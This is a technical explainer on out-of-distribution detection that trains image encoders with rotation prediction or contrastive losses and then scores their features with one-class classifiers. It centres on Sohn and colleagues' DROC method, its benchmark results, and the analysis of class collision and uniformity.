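# Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning with One-Class Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection

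## Detecting unfamiliar inputs from normal examples alone

Out-of-distribution detection is the recognition of inputs that do not come from a model's training distribution. A camera on a production line photographs thousands of sound parts before a cracked one, and a hospital may hold many scans of healthy tissue but hardly any of a rare disease. In such settings, a detector has to work from normal examples alone, which are drawn from the training distribution, and still flag outliers, which are test inputs from outside it.

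Contrastive self-supervised learning with one-class classifiers uses normal examples alone to build a detector for unfamiliar inputs, mostly images, in two stages. In the first stage, a neural network called the encoder learns to turn each input into a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes it. The encoder needs no labels because it learns by comparing altered copies of the normal examples. In the second stage, a simple statistical model called the one-class classifier learns what the feature vectors of normal examples look like and scores how well a new input's feature vector fits them.

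An ordinary classifier would need examples of both normal and abnormal inputs. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* that labelled anomalies often do not exist, and that the few available rarely cover all the ways an input can be abnormal. Any input that is not normal counts as an anomaly, so no sample of anomalies can represent the rest.

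Researchers usually define the task formally as scoring an input and then deciding whether it is normal. Golan and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations*, start from a set S of normal examples and look for a function n_S(x) that is higher the more likely x is to be normal. The detector accepts x if n_S(x) ≥ λ and flags it otherwise. Raising the threshold λ catches more outliers but also causes more false alarms. A high threshold makes sense where a missed case could do serious harm, as in medical diagnosis or fraud detection, but in monitoring a large data stream it would soon produce more false alarms than staff could handle.

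Detecting outliers from normal examples alone relies on what Ruff and colleagues call the concentration assumption, that most normal examples lie in a small region where their density p⁺(x) is high, while outliers may lie anywhere. An input x is then an outlier if p⁺(x) ≤ τ for some small τ. A detector can replace the density with any score that ranks inputs in the same order.

### One task under several names

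Several research communities have worked on this problem separately, using overlapping terms. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, distinguish the terms by their training data. Novelty detection and one-class classification assume a clean training set whose members share one concept, such as "dog". Anomaly detection, strictly speaking, starts from unfiltered data that may already contain a few anomalies. Out-of-distribution detection usually starts from several normal classes, often with labels, and expects the model to classify familiar inputs as well as reject unfamiliar ones. Salehi and colleagues add that researchers use the terms interchangeably, and that the different fields often use similar methods but test them differently.

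Ruff and colleagues define the terms differently. If the normal data are cats, a dog is an anomaly, a rare breed such as the LaPerm is an outlier, and a newly bred kind of cat is a novelty. They then drop the distinction because the same methods detect all three. "Outlier" works well enough as the general term, with "anomaly" for a defect or a disease.

Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, separate covariate shift, where the inputs look different but their labels still hold, from semantic shift, where new concepts appear. For a model trained on dogs sitting on grass, a dog in a raincoat against a dark background is covariate shift and a fox is semantic shift. Both fall outside the training distribution, but someone who wants a dog detector would not want the dog in the raincoat flagged. Which differences matter cannot be determined from the data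 alone and depends largely on the choice of training task.

### How researchers test a detector

Three kinds of test recur in this literature. In the one-vs-rest test, researchers treat one class of a labelled dataset as normal and all the others as outliers. CIFAR-10, the most common choice, holds 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. Golan and El-Yaniv train on the 5,000 training images of one class, say horses, and score all 10,000 test images, of which 1,000 show horses. They repeat this for each class and average the ten results. The same protocol works on the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100, on the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST and on a set of cat and dog photographs.

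In the dataset-vs-dataset test, one whole dataset is normal and a different dataset supplies the outliers. Golan and El-Yaniv also ran this test, with CIFAR-10 as normal and resized Tiny ImageNet images as outliers, though they trained that network with class labels too. The normal data are more varied than in a one-vs-rest test, but the two datasets may differ in resizing, framing or source, and a detector can use those differences to separate them without relying on what the images show.

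Defect tests are closer to industrial use. The standard one is MVTec, a set of photographs of manufactured objects and textures in 15 categories. A detector trains on images of flawless items and must then find the flawed ones. The defect may be a scratch that covers a tiny part of the image, so testers often measure both how well a detector identifies defective images and how well it locates the defective pixels. Success in one kind of test does not guarantee success in another, because a feature that distinguishes horses from trucks may not help detect a scratch.

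Nearly all of these studies report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, and do not set a threshold. The AUROC is the probability that a random normal example scores as more normal than a random outlier. Suppose three normal examples score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two outliers score 0.7 and 0.3. The normal example scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.6 and 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Random scores give 50% whatever the proportion of outliers in the test set, and perfect separation gives 100%.

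A detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the threshold someone would use in practice. Many papers on out-of-distribution detection therefore also report the false-positive rate at 95% detection of normal examples. The tester sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of the normal examples, then measures the share of outliers it also accepts. Lower is better. The toy case has only three normal examples, so accepting at least 95% of them means accepting all three. The threshold drops to 0.6, the detector accepts the outlier at 0.7, and the rate is 50%. In this measure "positive" means normal, while in much of the anomaly literature it means an alarm. Papers also use the textbook error terms inconsistently. Golan and El-Yaniv call a false alarm on a normal example a type II error, while Ruff and colleagues call it a type I error.

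### Four one-class classifiers

The second stage of the method uses old, simple tools. Here f(x) is the feature vector of x, and x₁, …, xₙ are the normal training examples.

The one-class support vector machine (OC-SVM) looks for a boundary directly. A kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs, implicitly maps the data into a new space, and the machine finds the flat surface there that separates the data from the origin by the widest margin:

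$$\min_{w,\rho,\xi}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2-\rho+\frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle w,\varphi(f(x_i))\rangle\ \ge\ \rho-\xi_i,\quad \xi_i\ge 0.$$

Here φ is the kernel's map, w and ρ fix the position of the surface, and each slack variable ξᵢ allows one example to fall on the wrong side at a price. Once the machine has solved this problem, the score of a new input is

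$$s(x)=\sum_{i}\alpha_i\,k(f(x_i),f(x))-\rho,\qquad k(u,v)=\exp(-\gamma\|u-v\|^2).$$

The score is a weighted sum of the new input's similarities to certain training examples, called support vectors, minus a fixed threshold. The parameter ν, between 0 and 1, caps the share of training examples that may fall outside the boundary. The user also has to choose the kernel width through γ, which is hard without outliers to test on. Training time grows at least with the square of the number of examples, and the finished model must keep its support vectors in memory. A related method, support vector data description (SVDD), encloses the data in the smallest ball instead of using a flat surface. The two methods are equivalent with the Gaussian kernel above.

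Kernel density estimation (KDE) has no boundary to optimise. It places a small bump on every normal example and measures how high the bumps pile up at the new point. Sohn, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning and Evaluating Representations for Deep One-Class Classification*, write the score as

$$\mathrm{KDE}_\gamma(x)=\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\left(-\gamma\|f(x)-f(x_i)\|^2\right).$$

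KDE makes no assumption about the overall shape of the normal data, so it needs many examples. Its error shrinks at a rate of about n^(−1/d), where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of features. With ten features, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as much data. KDE also compares each new input with every training example, and a single bump width has to suit both crowded and sparse regions. According to Ruff and colleagues, KDE and the OC-SVM both implicitly assume that outliers are equally likely to appear anywhere in the space.

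The Gaussian score replaces the many bumps by one. It fits a single bell-shaped cloud to the features, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and measures the distance of a new input from the centre:

$$s(x)=-(f(x)-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f(x)-\mu).$$

The quantity after the minus sign is the squared Mahalanobis distance. It measures distance relative to how much normal examples vary in each direction, so the same deviation counts for less along a direction in which they vary widely than along one in which they vary little. If the normal features form one elliptical cloud, the error falls at the much faster rate of n^(−1/2), so four times the data halves it. If they form two separate clusters, the empty region between them gets the best score. The model stores only a mean and a covariance matrix, so it needs the least computation of the four at test time. With fewer examples than features, the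 matrix is not invertible, and practitioners have to shrink it toward a simpler matrix or add a small constant to its diagonal.

Nearest-neighbour similarity asks only for the closest match among the normal examples:

$$s(x)=\max_{i}\ \frac{f(x)^{\top}f(x_i)}{\|f(x)\|\,\|f(x_i)\|}.$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two feature vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Salehi and colleagues describe CSI, a contrastive detector from 2020, as multiplying this value by the length of the feature vector. The score assumes that the angle between two vectors reflects a useful similarity, but it assumes nothing about clusters or shapes. It requires no fitting, but the detector must search all the stored features at test time. A single outlier among the training examples is also enough to make the detector accept similar outliers as normal.

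### Why raw pixels defeat them

All four tools work on any list of numbers, including the raw pixels of a photograph, but they perform poorly without an encoder, that is, with f(x) = x. Golan and El-Yaniv tested the OC-SVM on raw pixels and gave it an advantage by choosing its settings using the test results. Its average AUROC was still only 62.0% on CIFAR-10 and 51.7%, barely above chance, on cats against dogs.

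Pixel distance is a poor measure of whether two images show the same kind of object. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a white cat that is closer, pixel by pixel, to a white dog than to other cats. A shared background can also make pictures of unrelated objects similar. The classes on which pixel methods succeed are consistent with this. In the first deep one-class experiments on CIFAR-10, KDE on lightly compressed pixels did best on trucks, deer and frogs. Truck pictures tend to split horizontally into street and sky, and the deer and frog pictures have similar colours throughout. On Fashion-MNIST, where each image shows a single garment on an empty background, the raw-pixel OC-SVM reached 92.8%.

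High dimensionality also makes density estimation difficult. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and KDE converges too slowly in that many dimensions for any realistic dataset to be large enough. More elaborate density models also have problems. Sohn and colleagues cite findings that deep generative models assign high density to background pixels or learn only local pixel correlations.

### Training the network and the boundary together

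The obvious remedy is a network that learns better features, and the obvious way to train it is on the one-class objective itself. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, did this with Deep SVDD. Their network φ with weights W maps every normal example as close as possible to a fixed centre c:

$$\min_{W}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\phi(x_i;W)-c\|^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\ell}\|W^{\ell}\|^2.$$

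The second term only keeps the weights small. At test time, an example's anomaly score is its distance from the centre. Bringing all the normal examples together should require the network to extract what they have in common, so an outlier without those traits should land further away.

A network can bring the outputs together much more easily by ignoring its input and always outputting c, which makes the first term exactly zero, the lowest possible value. The ball around the data then shrinks to a single point, outliers land on that point too, and every input gets the same score. This failure is called hypersphere collapse, or feature collapse. Nothing in the objective prevents it, because no term requires the network to keep any outputs apart.

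Ruff and colleagues proved that three ordinary design choices allow collapse. If the centre c is trainable, training can set all the network's weights to zero and move c to match the resulting constant output. If any hidden layer has a bias term, a constant added regardless of the input, the network can ignore the input and use the constant to produce c. A bounded activation function, whose output levels off at a nonzero maximum or minimum, can saturate for every input and so act as a bias term. They therefore fixed c at the network's mean output just before one-class training began, removed all bias terms and used unbounded activations.

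These proofs show that a collapsed solution exists and is optimal (ignoring the weight penalty, in the case of bias terms), but not that training always finds it. However, Salehi and colleagues report that Deep SVDD does map everything to one point when training runs for many epochs. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) removes the restrictions on the architecture and counters collapse either by injecting noise or by adding a penalty when the features in a training batch vary too little. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) still lists collapse as the first deficiency of plain Deep SVDD.

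Joint training also brought little improvement on natural images. In results from Ruff and colleagues, Deep SVDD averages 94.8% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, against 91.3% for a kernel OC-SVM, but both average 64.8% on CIFAR-10. Using a small part of the test data to choose the OC-SVM's kernel width gave it some help, but a network that learns its own features should still have had a larger advantage. Compactness alone seems to be a weak training signal.

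Among other remedies, Ruff and colleagues' review lists freezing the features before fitting the boundary, so that the one-class classifier cannot collapse them. The encoder must then learn from a different task that also requires no labels or outliers.

### Learning by predicting a transformation

Self-supervised learning creates a training task by generating labels from the data itself. In augmentation prediction, the network predicts which transformation was applied to an image. Golan and El-Yaniv used 72 transformations, covering every combination of flipping or not flipping, nine shifts (including no shift) and four rotations. Each normal image yields 72 labelled copies, which are used to train an ordinary classifier with 72 outputs.

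Their detector has only one stage, because the transformation classifier itself provides the score. A new image goes through all k transformations, and the simple version of the score averages the probability that the classifier gives to the right answer each time:

$$\hat n_S(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\left[y(T_j(x))\right]_j,$$

where y(T_j(x)) is the vector of predicted probabilities for the image under transformation j. The main version fits a probability distribution to the whole vector and does slightly better. Either way, the idea is that a network trained on horses recognises a rotated horse with confidence and does worse on a rotated truck. The average AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose to 86.0%, and on cats against dogs to 88.8%.

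The transformation used in training has to change normal examples visibly. In an experiment with digits, a network trained only to tell images from their mirror images separated 8s, the normal class, from 3s with an AUROC of just 64.6%. An 8 looks much the same in a mirror, so the network learned almost nothing from the task. The AUROC was 95.7% with "3" as the normal class and "8" as the outlier, and 91.9% with "8" as normal and a shift of seven pixels in place of the mirror image. The transformation should also leave the content intact, since blurring, sharpening and changing the brightness curve made the detector worse. The detector also performed poorly on mixed normal classes, with an AUROC of 58.0% for the CIFAR-100 superclass of non-insect invertebrates.

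Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, built on rotation. Their self-supervised loss asks for the angle of each of four copies:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rot}}(x)=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{r\in\{0°,90°,180°,270°\}}-\log p(r\mid R_r(x)),$$

where R_r turns the image by r. They argue that the task forces the network to represent shape, because the texture of a zebra's coat does not reveal whether the zebra is upside down. The loss also blocks the easy way out that Deep SVDD leaves open. A network with the same output for every input can do no better than give each angle a probability of one quarter, which leaves the loss at log 4, or about 1.39. Any feature that distinguishes up from down brings it lower. In the one-vs-rest test on CIFAR-10 their detector scores 90.1%, according to the comparison by Sohn and colleagues.

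Rotation prediction depends on normal images having a right way up. Images of microscope slides or round metal nuts may not have one, unlike photographs of horses. When Sohn and colleagues randomly rotated the CIFAR-10 images before training, the detection score from rotation-prediction features fell to 60.7%. CutPaste, a later method for detecting defects, also trains on a classification task, but it pastes a patch into the image instead of rotating it.

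### Learning by comparing views

A contrastive loss trains the network to identify which two altered copies come from the same image, rather than to name the transformation applied. The best-known form comes from SimCLR, a method for learning image features that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues published in 2020. Sohn and colleagues applied this loss to one-class data.

Training proceeds in batches of M images. Random cropping, flipping, colour jitter, conversion to grey and blurring turn each image x into two views, A(x) and A′(x). These are view augmentations, transformations that the features should learn to ignore. The encoder f turns each view into a feature vector, and a small extra network on top of it, the projection head g, turns that vector into another, which the method scales to length one: φ(x) = g(f(x)) / ‖g(f(x))‖. The loss for the batch is the average of

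$$-\log\frac{\exp\left(\phi(A(x))^{\top}\phi(A'(x))/\tau\right)}{\exp\left(\phi(A(x))^{\top}\phi(A'(x))/\tau\right)+\sum_{i=1}^{M-1}\exp\left(\phi(A(x))^{\top}\phi(A(x_i))/\tau\right)}.$$

The numerator contains the similarity between the two views of x. The sum in the denominator runs over views of the other M − 1 images, the negatives. The loss is low when the two views of an image lie close together and far from the negatives. As with rotation, a constant output does badly, because all the terms become equal, the fraction is 1/M and the loss stays at log M.

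The temperature τ sets how sharply the loss concentrates on the closest negatives. In a batch of three, suppose the two views of x have a similarity of 0.9 and the negatives have similarities of 0.3 and 0.1 to x. With τ = 1, the fraction is about 0.50 and the loss is 0.69, so training keeps pushing the negatives away from x, with 55% of the push applied to the nearer one. With τ = 0.1, the fraction is 0.997 and the loss is almost zero, so little push remains, and 88% of it is applied to the nearer negative.

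The layer that feeds the loss directly becomes too specialised to the training task and loses other information about the image. Placing a projection head between f, the feature extractor, and the loss helps f keep that information, and the detector discards the head after training. Sohn and colleagues found that features from f detected outliers better than the head's output did. A deeper head improved the features from f further, while the head's own output got worse.

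Contrastive learning was designed for data with many classes and suits one-class data less well. With only one class, the negatives belong to the same class as x, so the loss pushes apart examples that should stay together (class collision). The loss also tends to spread the features evenly over the sphere (uniformity), which leaves no empty region for outliers.

### Two stages in place of one

Before 2020, Golan and El-Yaniv had already tried feeding learned features to a classical one-class model. They used an OC-SVM on features from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, and gained almost nothing over raw pixels. Sohn and colleagues changed the source of the features. They also questioned the common practice of scoring examples with the transformation classifier, which is good at telling rotations apart but not necessarily at telling normal examples from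 outliers.

They tested this by holding the encoder fixed and changing only the scorer. With a network trained to predict rotations, the built-in rotation classifier had a mean AUROC of 83.1% over five image datasets, while KDE on the same network's features had 86.6%. Adding a projection head during training raised this to 88.2%. The gain from changing the scorer varied by dataset. It was only 0.3 points on cats against dogs, but AUROC rose from 51.4% to 77.4% on celebrity faces, where the outliers are faces with eyeglasses, and from 71.0% to 83.5% on MVTec defects.

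| Method, one-vs-rest test on CIFAR-10 | Mean AUROC | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| OC-SVM on raw pixels | 62.0% | Golan and El-Yaniv |
| OC-SVM on autoencoder features | 62.4% | Golan and El-Yaniv |
| OC-SVM on features of an untrained network | 61.2% | Sohn and colleagues |
| Deep SVDD | 64.8% | Ruff and colleagues |
| Classifier of 72 transformations | 86.0% | Golan and El-Yaniv |
| KDE on denoising-autoencoder features | 83.5% | Sohn and colleagues |
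| KDE on rotation-prediction features, with projection head | 91.3% | Sohn and colleagues |

The papers used different architectures, so some of the rise in scores from the sixties to the high eighties comes from better networks rather than better training tasks. Sohn and colleagues used the same architecture across their experiments, and their denoising autoencoder (trained to restore corrupted images) scored 83.5% on CIFAR-10, only eight points below rotation prediction. On cats against dogs, the same autoencoder scored 57.3% and rotation prediction scored 86.4%, so the training task accounts for most of the difference there.

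Because the two stages are separate, the first is not designed to make the normal class compact, even though that would help the second. Separating them does let the builder change either one without changing the other.

1. Collect normal examples. They need no labels, but someone has to vouch that few or no outliers are among them.
2. Choose a self-supervised task, either augmentation prediction or a contrastive loss, and train the encoder and projection head on it.
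3. Discard the projection head, freeze the encoder and compute the feature vector f(x) of every normal example, usually scaled to length one.
4. Fit a one-class classifier to these vectors: an OC-SVM, KDE, a Gaussian or a nearest-neighbour index.
5. Pass each new input through the frozen encoder and score its features with the one-class classifier.
6. Flag the input if its score falls below a threshold, for instance the value that 95% of a held-out set of normal examples exceed.

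## Sohn and colleagues: contrastive learning on rotated copies

Sohn and colleagues found that the plain contrastive loss does worse than rotation prediction in the first stage of this recipe. Its mean AUROC over five image datasets was 86.9%, against 88.2% for rotation prediction with a projection head, even though contrastive features were among the best available for ordinary image classification. They attributed the gap to two properties of the loss, class collision and uniformity, and changed the training to weaken both. The main change adds rotated copies of every normal image and treats each copy as a separate image. Later papers call the resulting method DROC.

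### Class collision

The term comes from *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning* by Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019), which asks why contrastive features help classifiers at all. In their model, unlabelled data come from hidden classes such as dogs and trees, and a positive pair consists of two random draws from one class. The negatives are random draws from all the data, so some of them belong to the pair's class by accident. If q is the probability of that accident, the loss with a single negative splits into two parts:

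$$L=q\,L_{\text{same}}+(1-q)\,L_{\text{different}}.$$

Only the second part carries information about how classes differ. Arora and colleagues prove that the loss of a simple classifier built on the features is at most (L − q)/(1 − q), plus a term that shrinks as the training set grows. With ten equally common classes, q is 0.1 and the bound is useful. With one class, q is 1, so the second part of the loss disappears and the bound is undefined because its denominator is zero. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) still defines class collision as a negative having the same label as the positive pair.

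The guarantee therefore does not cover one-class data, but this model does not imply that normal examples will scatter. In the model, the positive is a different member of the class, and L_same is smallest when all members share one feature vector. In practice, the positive is a second view of the same image, so training can also lower the loss by moving every image away from every other.

A small calculation shows how strong that incentive is. Take a normal image x whose two views have a similarity of 0.9, and seven other normal images that each have a similarity of 0.5 to x. At a temperature of 0.5, the loss is

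$$-\log\frac{e^{0.9/0.5}}{e^{0.9/0.5}+7e^{0.5/0.5}}=-\log\frac{6.05}{6.05+19.03}=1.42.$$

Moving the seven images to a similarity of 0 lowers the loss to 0.77. Making the two views of x identical without moving the seven lowers it only to 1.27. Putting all eight images at a single point, the goal of Deep SVDD, raises it to log 8, or 2.08. So training scatters the normal examples. At a temperature of 0.2, the value Sohn and colleagues used, moving the seven images to a similarity of 0 lowers the loss from 0.67 to 0.07.

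Lunardi, Banabila and colleagues (2025) argue in *Contrastive Representation Modeling for Anomaly Detection* that the damage grows as the normal examples become more alike. Few negatives in a batch of mixed photographs show the same thing as x, but when every photograph is of one factory part, all the negatives show practically the same object as x, and the loss still pushes them away from it.

### Uniformity

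The second problem concerns where the scattered features end up. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, worked out what the contrastive loss optimises when there are very many negatives. As their number N grows, the loss minus log N approaches

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(x)^{\top}\phi(x^{+})\right]+\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{x^{-}}\,e^{\phi(x)^{\top}\phi(x^{-})/\tau}\right],$$

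where x⁺ is the positive and x⁻ a negative. The first term is smallest when the two views of an image always have the same features. The second is smallest when the features spread perfectly evenly over the sphere, provided some encoder can achieve that. The distance from this limit shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/2), so more negatives bring the loss closer to it. On a finite set of images no encoder can satisfy both terms exactly, and training has to settle for a compromise.

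Wang and Isola consider an even spread desirable because it preserves as much information about the images as possible. They trained an encoder on all ten CIFAR-10 classes with two output numbers, so that the features lay on a circle, and the contrastive features spread more evenly around it than those of an ordinary classifier. An even spread does no harm when there are many classes, since each class can occupy its own region of the sphere and a classifier can separate them.

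With only one class, the features of normal examples fill the whole feature space. Suppose the features of 36 normal images sit on a circle, one every 10 degrees. Any outlier then lies within 5 degrees of a normal feature, a cosine similarity of at least 0.996. A new normal image also lies within 5 degrees of one, so neither KDE nor nearest-neighbour similarity can separate the two. If the same 36 features occupied only a quarter of the circle, an outlier on the far side could be 135 degrees from the nearest of them.

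The circle exaggerates how close the neighbours are. DROC's projection head outputs 128 numbers, and 5,000 images are too few to cover a sphere with that many dimensions. The closest of 5,000 randomly placed vectors would typically have a similarity of only about 0.3 to a new point. The conclusion still holds, because a new normal image would be just as far from its neighbours as an outlier. If normal features are spread perfectly evenly, no position on the sphere is more normal than any other, so a score based on position does no better than chance.

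### Rotated copies as separate images

Distribution augmentation changes the images that go into the contrastive loss but not the loss itself. Suppose a batch contains two photographs of horses. The method rotates each photograph by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, which makes eight instances. It then creates two views of each instance with the usual crops and colour changes. This step doesn't include rotation, so both views of an instance have the same orientation.

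Each instance now has one positive, which is its own second view, and seven negatives. For the upright copy of A, the negatives are the three rotated copies of A and all four copies of B. The network has to treat A upright and A on its side as different images, although they show the same horse. After training, Sohn and colleagues fit the one-class classifier as before, using only the features of the original normal images.

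Class collision becomes weaker because only one of A's seven negatives is another upright horse. Upright horses make up about a quarter of the negatives in a large batch, compared with all of them in plain contrastive learning. Repeating the earlier calculation with all seven negatives at a similarity of 0.5 again gives a loss of 1.42. Moving only the six rotated copies to 0 lowers the loss to 0.89, and moving the upright B to 0 as well lowers it to 0.77. Training can therefore get four fifths of the reduction without separating the two upright horses, though some incentive to separate them remains.

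Li and Sohn (2021), in *Discovering Anomalous Data with Self-Supervised Learning*, explain that rotated copies reduce the uniformity of the upright images' features by taking up part of the sphere, although the features of the whole enlarged dataset may still spread over all of it. On the circle, four orientations with equal shares would confine the upright horses to 90 degrees, and an outlier that landed in the other 270 degrees would get a low score. The loss doesn't guarantee that a truck will land there, so the method's success depends on how the network generalises. Sohn and colleagues attribute that success to the reduced uniformity, while CSI, developed at the same time with a similar loss, treats the rotated copies as stand-ins for outliers.

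DROC needs less information from the images than rotation prediction does, because it only has to distinguish an image from the same image rotated further, without identifying the angle. It still reached 92.4% on the randomly rotated CIFAR-10 images on which rotation prediction failed.

The method also works with transformations other than rotation. With mirror images alone as the added copies, it scored 90.7% on CIFAR-10. The best single model used four versions of each image: the original, its mirror image, a quarter turn and a mirrored quarter turn. It scored 93.7%, compared with 92.5% for the four rotations in the main experiments. Combining the scores of 25 models, trained with five sets of copies and five random seeds, raised this to 94.6%.

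### A small batch and a deep head

Contrastive learning for ordinary classification generally benefits from large numbers of negatives, and Wang and Isola mention a system that uses 65,536. By their theorem, more negatives also make the features more uniform. Sohn and colleagues therefore used fewer. They tried batch sizes from 8 to 512 on CIFAR-10, and 32 gave the best detection. At large batch sizes, the head output of a plain contrastive network was spread almost evenly, and its AUROC was only slightly above 50%. Batches below 16 produced less uniform features but worse detection, which they attribute to the network learning less about the images when it has too few to compare.

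The projection head protects the encoder from some of this pressure, because the loss acts on the head's output and spreads the features there. Sohn and colleagues chose a head with eight hidden layers, the deepest they tried. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell when they removed any one of the three measures: the small batch, the head or the rotated copies.

They chose these settings using labelled outliers. For each method, they compared learning rates and head depths on 500 normal images and 500 outliers from CIFAR-10. For the contrastive methods, they also compared temperatures and batch sizes. They kept the settings fixed for every other dataset. The CIFAR-10 results therefore depend partly on labelled outliers, which a one-class detector is not supposed to use. The results on the other datasets are a fairer test, although someone who starts with no outliers could not repeat the tuning.

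### Results on five datasets

The main comparison covers five image datasets, including CelebA, a set of celebrity faces in which those with eyeglasses are the outliers. Sohn and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, from random weights for each normal class and averaged the results of five runs. For comparison, they also used features from ResNet-50, a larger network that others had trained on labeled photos from ImageNet.

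| Encoder training | Scorer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | Cats and dogs | CelebA | Mean AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation prediction, no head | Built-in rotation classifier | 86.8 | 80.3 | 87.4 | 86.1 | 51.4 | 83.1 |
| Rotation prediction, no head | KDE | 89.3 | 81.9 | 94.6 | 86.4 | 77.4 | 86.6 |
| Rotation prediction, with head | KDE | 91.3 | 84.1 | 95.8 | 86.4 | 69.5 | 88.2 |
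| Plain contrastive | OC-SVM | 89.0 | 82.4 | 93.9 | 87.7 | 83.5 | 86.9 |
| DROC | OC-SVM | 92.5 | 86.5 | 94.8 | 89.6 | 84.5 | 89.9 |
| ImageNet labels | OC-SVM | 80.0 | 83.7 | 91.8 | 74.5 | 81.4 | 84.0 |

The CelebA results suggest why KDE performs better on the rotation features than the built-in classifier does. A face with glasses is just as upright as one without, so a classifier that recognises the angle should be equally confident about both. KDE's much higher score on the same features means that they contain information about glasses that the classifier did not use.

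Heatmaps support the same conclusion. KDE is differentiable, so Sohn and colleagues could trace its score back through the encoder to the pixels that influenced it most. With DROC features, the maps highlighted dogs' faces and eyeglasses. Maps for the built-in rotation classifier sometimes highlighted a person in the background of a pet photograph, even though that classifier's AUROC on cats and dogs was only 3.5 points lower. A few examples aren't enough to tell how often this happens.

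In the slides by Sohn and colleagues, adding a projection head to rotation prediction improves results on three of the five datasets and leaves cats and dogs unchanged, but lowers CelebA from 77.4% to 69.5%. This may be because the head's depth, chosen on CIFAR-10, does not suit a task where normal examples and outliers differ in one small detail, though no experiment tests this.

The exception barely affects the reported mean because Sohn and colleagues weight each dataset by its number of classes. CIFAR-100 accounts for 47% of the mean and CelebA for 2%. If all five datasets count equally, the head slightly lowers the mean for rotation prediction, from 85.9% to 85.4%, and plain contrastive learning scores higher, at 87.3%. Plain contrastive learning therefore looks worse than rotation prediction partly because of the weighting. DROC has the highest mean under either weighting, with 89.6%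 when the datasets count equally. It beats plain contrastive learning on every dataset in the table, but rotation prediction beats DROC on Fashion-MNIST.

The gain from rotated copies varies even more between classes. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC rises from 86.0% to 96.5% when ships are the normal class, but only from 87.7% to 88.1% for birds. Among the CIFAR-100 superclasses, it rises from 60.0% to 85.1% for large outdoor scenes but falls from 77.0% to 73.4% for household furniture, where rotation prediction with the same kind of classifier reaches 88.6%. DROC does much better than the older transformation classifiers on mixed classes such as non-insect invertebrates, where it scores 82.7% and the rotation classifier scores 61.8%.

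Lunardi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with the ordinary contrastive loss and rotated negatives, and scored images by their nearest neighbour. Their AUROC was 92.2% on CIFAR-10, 86.3% on CIFAR-100, 95.7% on Fashion-MNIST and 88.1% on cats and dogs, all within 1.5 points of DROC's figures in the table.

### Does lower uniformity explain the gain?

To test their diagnosis, Sohn and colleagues measured how far the head outputs were from an even spread. They used the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of samples, to compare the outputs with points drawn uniformly from the sphere. A value near zero means the outputs are almost uniform. They compared the logarithm of this distance with the AUROC for plain contrastive and DROC models trained on CIFAR-10 at five batch sizes from 32 to 512, with five random seeds each.

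Models whose head outputs were further from uniformity detected outliers better. The correlation between this distance and detection performance was 0.91 when the detector used the head outputs and 0.77 when it used the encoder features. The lower figure therefore relates the spread at one layer to detection at another. It is more relevant because the finished detector discards the head.

These correlations fit the diagnosis but do not isolate the cause, because the models differ in more than uniformity. Smaller batches have fewer negatives and, for the same number of passes through the data, give more weight updates. A batch of 32 gives 16 times as many as a batch of 512. Rotated copies quadruple the training images and force the network to represent orientation, which helps detection in rotation prediction without any contrastive loss. Using smaller batches or rotated copies could therefore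 improve the features and reduce uniformity as a side effect. The correlation would probably also have been weaker if it had included batches smaller than 16, where detection got worse although uniformity continued to fall.

A cleaner experiment would hold the batch size and the rotations fixed and change the spread alone. Wang and Isola provide a suitable tool, a measure of uniformity that a network can optimise directly:

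$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}}=\log\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[e^{-t\|\phi(x)-\phi(y)\|^2}\right],\qquad t>0.$$

It is lowest when the features are spread evenly. Adding it to the training loss with a positive or negative weight would push the features toward or away from uniformity, and any change in AUROC would be easier to interpret.

Other studies give the diagnosis some support, though each has complications. Reiss and Hoshen (2021), in *Mean-Shifted Contrastive Loss for Anomaly Detection*, started from ImageNet features, in which normal images already sit close together, and continued training with the plain contrastive loss. The features became more uniform and detection quickly got worse. However, the training also destroyed useful properties of the original features and did not make the two views of an image more similar, so uniformity was again not the only thing that changed. *Feature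 Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) compares classifiers trained with labels and finds that lower uniformity goes with better density-based detection but worse classification. *RoCA* (2025) raises the same objection to uniformity for time series and trains without negatives.

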